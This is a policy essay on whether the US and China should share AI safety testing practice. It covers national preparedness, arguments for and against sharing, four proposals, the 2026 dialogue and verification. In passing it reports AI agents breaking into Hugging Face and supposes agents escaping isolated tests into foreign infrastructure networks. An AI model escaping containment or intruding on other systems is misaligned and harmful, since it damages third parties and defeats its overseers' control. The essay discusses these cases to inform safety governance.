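Most countries have no company that could build a model like Mythos or GLM-5.3, but their hospitals and banks can still be attacked with one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a Chinese-led study with a co-leader from the University of Cambridge, rated 24 countries on 22 aspects of their preparedness. It used public information up to the end of August.

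Sixteen of the 24 had fairly stable arrangements for writing and updating standards. Eleven had them for safety research, seven for sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders, six for reporting incidents and only five for controlling how models are deployed. Countries have evidently found it easier to write rules than to build the skills to check them. According to the study, the sample should not be treated as a ranking. Like other counts based on public evidence, it makes a country that tests in secret look unprepared.

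If Kenya's institute wanted to know how dangerous GLM-5.3 was, it could run Cybench without asking anyone, compare the scores with published ones, and then test whether the model's refusals work as well in Kiswahili as in English. The Kiswahili test would be a real contribution, because few engineers in San Francisco or Beijing could check the answers themselves.

The institute could recruit local virologists to write and check their own biology questions. Nuclear questions would be much harder to develop, because a country without a weapons programme has no experts who could mark the answers.

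Computing power would limit which tests the institute could run. To keep its questions private, it would have to run GLM-5.3 on its own machines instead of paying a hosting company. Tse and colleagues note that serving and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so a small institute probably couldn't measure what a well-funded attacker might do with the weights.

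A smaller country would have even less chance with closed models, because it has less to offer a developer in return for access. Britain has one of the most experienced institutes in the world, and it still lost access to Fable 5 in June and reportedly got no early access to Mythos 5.1. A smaller country could ask to see results from a partner such as AISI, but then it would depend on the partner's judgement.

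A country with no AI developer also has different options for acting on test results. Kenya, for example, can't delay a Chinese release, but it can tell hospitals which flaws to fix first or keep a model out of government offices until someone has added filters. For these decisions, a timely and reliable result matters more than using the latest American test.

Some of these countries can also help the two rivals work together. Singapore hosted a meeting of experts on 18 and 19 May 2026 that led to a shared list of research priorities, set out in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (lead writers Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The steering committee included Zhou Bowen, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, all in a personal capacity. The *Foreign Affairs* article suggests that Britain could also help by using AISI's expertise to discuss risk management with each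 side separately.

At the first meeting of his working group, in March, Zhou suggested a more ambitious step, exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results. American and Chinese officials are unlikely to accept each other's word about a closed model, but they might accept a result from Singapore on an open-weight model, especially if they could repeat the test themselves.

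## Whether to share safety practice with a rival

An American official who could help Z.ai test its models better would still have to decide whether to do it. The case for helping rests on four premises:

1. A failure or misuse of the rival's models would harm us.
2. The rival lacks the practice, or would get it later without our help.
3. If we shared the practice, the rival would use it.
4. The gain in safety outweighs what the rival gains in capability or in knowledge of us.

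The answer can differ from one practice to the next. The four premises might all hold for a checklist on isolating test machines but not for a method of writing exploits. A Chinese official deciding what to share with Americans could use the same argument with the countries swapped.

### Harm that crosses borders

Christina Knight and Scott Singer argue in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* that someone could use AI to make a pathogen or attack a hospital whether they live in "Dalian, Dallas, or Delhi". An attacker in Texas can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 as easily as an attacker in Shanghai can. Bessent said on 20 November that attackers were already using Chinese models, which he called "dangerous", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

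An accident could also do harm if one government mistook it for an attack. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing would reassure the other if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face four months before he wrote.

Bessent accepts that the danger is real but says the best defence is for American labs to keep their lead. On this view, the United States should focus on finding and fixing its own weaknesses and leave Chinese developers to look after their own models.

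A lead helps defenders find software flaws, as they did with Mythos Preview. But many users install fixes late, and there is no fix to install against a new virus. An American lead also wouldn't stop an agent from escaping a badly isolated test in Hangzhou. Sharing safety practice would take little away from work on defences, because a few engineers could explain how to isolate a test while everyone else continued that work.

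Many failures of Chinese models would not harm Americans. If a chatbot gives someone in Wuhan bad legal advice, that is mainly China's problem. The first premise therefore supports sharing safety practice only for the few dangers that can spread across borders.

### What China would find without help

Knight and Singer wrote in April 2026 that China lacked the technical infrastructure to measure and reduce catastrophic risks. Chinese labs have since done more of this work, and they can run public tests such as CyberGym without foreign help. The second premise is therefore false for most published methods. It is more plausible for elicitation and for the skill of running long cyber tests, which people learn mainly through practice.

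The usual argument against secrecy is that Chinese researchers would soon discover most of the techniques anyway, so withholding them would only delay their discovery. In a January 2025 commentary, RAND grants that there is some truth in this but argues that a lead of even a few months could be valuable, especially if progress at the top labs became much faster.

The same reply can support sharing. Suppose a Chinese developer would learn to test for some dangerous ability in January with American help, and in June without it. Any open-weight model it published in between could not be recalled, and the developer might have released it without knowing whether it had that ability. If a few months matter in the race for capability, they matter for safety too. Which matters more depends on how much the practice adds to capability and how much it adds to safety.

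The United States might also want help from China later. Sheehan points out that Chinese researchers have been inventive with much less computing power, and that the next breakthrough in testing could come from them. RAND thinks the United States can already learn from China about incident reporting. When RAND wrote, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing it.

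### Whether China would act on what it learned

A Chinese lab that treats safety as compliance may ignore a test that its regulator doesn't require. Beijing might also use safety work to bargain. Sheehan imagines Chinese officials offering to do more on safety if Washington loosens its controls on chips, and thinks the Americans should reject such an offer. A developer that tests its models only as a concession to a foreign government is unlikely to test them well.

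Knight and Singer find a more hopeful precedent in gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins to try to make them resistant to HIV. The Chinese government at first praised the work, then punished him after scientists around the world objected. International bodies encouraged China to develop standards, and a group of American senators proposed cooperation. China later outlawed unauthorised editing of inherited genes, required central approval for human gene-editing research, and set up a national ethics committee.

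The case shows that China will adopt foreign safety norms when it sees a reason to. It is weaker evidence about AI testing. Editing embryos offered no obvious strategic advantage, so China lost little by giving it up. China also adopted rules rather than skills, and rules are easier to copy. Knight and Singer say only that the rules match Western ones "on paper".

A better reason to expect China to use a good test is that its own hospitals and power grids are exposed to cyberattacks. The safety framework that Chinese authorities updated in September 2025 warns that AI could help people develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and that open-source models help misuse spread. The regulator could also make every Chinese developer run a cyber test by adding it to its compulsory list, whereas the American testing centre can only ask developers to run one.

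Chinese developers may still distrust the advice. On 1 December a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called American rules on advanced chips and overseas computing power an attempt to suppress Chinese AI (蕭, *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*, on the Hong Kong news site HK01). Anyone who believes that will suspect the same motive when an American recommends delaying a release. MacCarthy and Schonander expect a similar reaction if the US government uses safety talks to press China to give up open models. Advice on how to test an open model before publishing it would probably be more welcome than advice not to publish.

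### Safer models in more dangerous jobs

The last premise is the hardest to establish, and RAND makes the fullest case against it. Some safety techniques have other uses. Developers can use human feedback to train a model to respect freedom and equality, or to promote Communist Party ideology. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is meant to help show that a system is safe enough for its job, but in a few cases it has also inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their supply of chips.

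RAND's broader argument applies even to a technique that doesn't make a model more capable. Someone with better seatbelts and brakes may drive faster. American officials similarly feared that Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if the weapons had better locks. In the same way, organisations would probably use a more reliable and controllable AI for more sensitive work, including military work.

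RAND sees three dangers in sharing safety practice with China. It would make China a stronger competitor. Chinese forces might rely on AI that was slightly safer but still unreliable, and end up in a crisis they didn't intend. An AI system in a critical role might also cause a catastrophe that spread beyond China.

Whether the argument works depends on how much use grows relative to the fall in the failure rate. The number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. If a practice cuts the failure rate by 25%, total failures rise if use grows by more than a third, because 1 ÷ 0.75 is about 1.33. If use doubles, failures go up by half. The type of use matters too, since one error in a missile-warning system could do more damage than a million chatbot errors.

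Nobody has measured how much the use of AI would grow if it became safer, and RAND gives no estimate. China's armed forces may not wait for AI to become reliable. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says they have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. He also thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. If China's forces would use these systems anyway, withholding safety practice would leave the systems more prone to error.

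RAND's argument also applies to some practices much more than others. A filter that stops a model from helping people make a pathogen does not make the model better at choosing military targets, but techniques that stop it from inventing facts or disobeying instructions might well make a general more willing to use it. MacCarthy and Schonander's proposed agenda covers misuse, but also hallucinations, defective code, and ways to make a model do what its users intend, so RAND's objection applies more to it than to an agenda limited to misuse.

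Knight and Singer avoid some of the problem by limiting talks on safeguards to tools outside the model, such as content filters and restrictions on use. They would rule out anything that requires access to the model's inner workings. But the safeguards that are safest to share would do the least for open-weight models, the kind China mostly produces.

Sheehan suggests weighing how much safer a technique makes a model against how much more capable it makes it. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he thinks Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. He doesn't explain how to measure either percentage. Before sharing a technique, a lab could estimate both roughly by applying it to a model whose weights are already public and comparing the model's resistance to misuse and general ability before and after. This test would not show whether an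 army would trust the model more.

The rival may also learn something about us. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can learn just as much from American ones, for example by noticing which pathogens the Americans ask about.

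Sheehan counts some of this mutual knowledge as a benefit. Leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing will assume that it is neglecting safety to win the race, and may neglect safety themselves. Knowing more helps if the other side's testing is better than they feared. If the Americans found out that a leading Chinese lab did no testing for biological risks, they might offer help, or they might decide that caution was pointless.

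### Four proposals

The four works propose different exchanges, though none of them expects a binding treaty soon.

| Proposal | What to exchange | What to keep out |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Risk management frameworks, danger thresholds, incident reporting, experience of running a safety institute | Technical methods, as the safer choice |
| Knight and Singer | How to organise red teams and laboratory studies; filters and limits on use | Specific attacks, elicitation methods, hazardous science, safeguards that depend on a model's inner workings |
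| MacCarthy and Schonander | Testing protocols, red-teaming, alignment and containment techniques | Chip controls, access to American models, pressure to restrict open models |
| Sheehan | Emerging threats; ways to detect and reduce dangerous abilities, or only general approaches if the details are too risky | Techniques that add too much capability; bargaining over chips |

RAND's list would transfer the least skill in testing. It is meant partly to build the contacts between experts that later cooperation may depend on. Even this list carries some risk because, as RAND acknowledges, a good risk management framework could encourage wider use of AI.

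Knight and Singer would share much more, on the principle that the two countries should discuss how to look for dangers but not what they find. Experts might compare ways of using language models in place of human red-teamers, or discuss which harmless experiments can stand in for dangerous ones in a laboratory study. A Chinese team would not receive American elicitation methods, though it may know its own country's models well enough to manage without them.

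MacCarthy and Schonander want regular contact between technical experts in government, in which each side shares what it chooses and neither has to reciprocate. They take the idea of parallel action from Sheehan, who expects each country to make its most important decisions at home, for its own reasons, and sees the exchange as a way for both to get better at building AI safely.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Researchers could measure how much a technique adds to a model's abilities, and they could roughly estimate how quickly Chinese labs catch up by looking at earlier techniques. Whether safer AI leads to more dangerous uses is also a factual question, though it is harder to study.

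Other parts depend on values, because people who agree about the effects of sharing can weigh them differently. Suppose everyone agreed that sharing a method would halve the risk of a cross-border cyber disaster but also shorten the American lead by two weeks. Someone who thinks that lead protects the free world might refuse to share the method, while someone more afraid of an accident would share it.

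People who value the lead highly can still support talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter chip controls but also a dialogue confined to safety. He hopes for safety agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI, but MacCarthy and Schonander say that safety talks should not be used to limit what Chinese models can do.

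### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Knight and Singer, the Chinese side was more concerned with chip controls, and the talks failed because the delegations had different expertise and priorities.

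Presidents Biden and Xi did agree later that year that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But official talks on AI restarted only after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said then that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

They held the first session in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, chaired it. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese newspaper group UDN, describes an exchange of views on the risks and public benefits of AI.

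After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical apart from their names for the technology. Neither quoted passage promises an exchange of testing methods. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

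Bessent added the exchange of testing practices in his New York speech on 10 November. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, speaking at the same dinner, called for the two countries to expand cooperation in trade, technology and culture while managing their differences. American writers on AI safety mostly want to keep AI safety separate from such matters.

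Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said their countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control, according to China's official news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but the governments announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not released its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* was published.

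Bessent reported the main result for AI on 20 November, when he told the American broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks. Trump's position is unclear. He said both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he also told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

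None of these accounts describes an exchange of testing practice. Bessent said he expected one, but the reports of his interview after Shenzhen don't mention it. UDN reported that the governments had confirmed the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, which was the first obvious occasion for an exchange after Bessent's speech. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, proposed that the countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This is more ambitious than comparing methods, because it concerns developers' obligations.

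Such an exchange could be difficult because the dialogue is part of the trade talks. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to keep export controls out of the discussion, but the officials in charge also negotiate tariffs. Bessent's department also helped write the chip rule the United States issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting. His Chinese counterpart could easily respond to a question about cyber tests with a complaint about chips, which would repeat the trouble in Geneva.

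Both sides could reduce that risk by choosing their delegates carefully. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend pairing senior officials with technical experts from government. Knight and Singer would also include researchers outside government whom officials listen to, such as those at Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. An engineer who has debugged a failed test would probably learn more from meeting these researchers than from further talks on tariffs.

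### Confidence and verification

Even a successful exchange would leave each side unsure whether to trust the other to apply what it had learned. American experts might teach a Chinese developer to run a long cyber test properly, but from the lessons alone they could not tell whether the developer ran the test on its next model, made a serious effort or paid attention to the result. Chinese officials would know just as little about an American developer they had helped.

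Confidence-building measures, such as regular meetings, warnings, and explanations of each country's rules, make misunderstandings less likely. Each side chooses what to reveal, and the other has to decide whether to believe it. Verification instead gives the other side evidence it can check for itself.

The incident channel is a confidence-building measure. If an AI agent escaped from a test in Shanghai and entered an American power company's network, a Chinese official could call to say that it was an accident, which might prevent a dangerous reaction. But a government that had launched the attack deliberately could make the same call. China could support its account by handing over the agent's logs, which American experts could compare with traces on the company's machines. The comparison would begin to verify the claim, but the logs would also reveal what the agent could do.

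According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the understanding on military AI has no announced means of verification either, and neither government has explained how it would work in practice. The two governments would first have to define a major military action and decide how much a human must do, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

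Sheehan accepts that the US and China can't trust each other and doesn't think they need to. He hopes talks will build confidence in the other side's understanding of the risks. If Chinese officials say they take a danger seriously, an American expert can ask how they test for it, and vague answers will suggest they don't take it seriously. Good answers show only that they know how to test, so Sheehan would also analyze what China has an interest in doing.

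Sharing practice makes this kind of evidence less reliable. Once American experts have explained how a good test works, Chinese officials can give better answers without running any more tests. The Americans would learn more by asking about something they had not taught, such as what went wrong when a Chinese lab tried the method on its own model. People who have run a test can usually describe such problems.

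Verification matters less when each country would take a precaution whatever the other did. MacCarthy and Schonander give the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an example. Neither president wanted a machine to decide whether to use them, so neither made his restraint depend on the other's. The same may be true of isolating a cyber test, because an agent that escapes could damage systems in the developer's own country.

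Delaying a profitable model is different. Z.ai might be willing to wait another month before publishing weights, but only if its American competitors did too, since it would otherwise lose customers to them. Each side would then want proof that the other was keeping its word. Sheehan's approach, "AI safety in parallel", suits precautions that a country would take alone, and he admits it may prove insufficient.

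Open-weight models would allow a modest start on verification. A Chinese developer could run an agreed set of tests before release and send the scores to American testers, who would repeat the tests once the weights were public. A single mismatch might reflect a different set-up, but if a developer's own scores were repeatedly much lower than everyone else's, its reports would lose credibility. The check would come too late to stop the release of a dangerous model, but over several releases it would show whether a developer was using what it had learned. American companies that publish weights could submit to the same check by Chinese testers.
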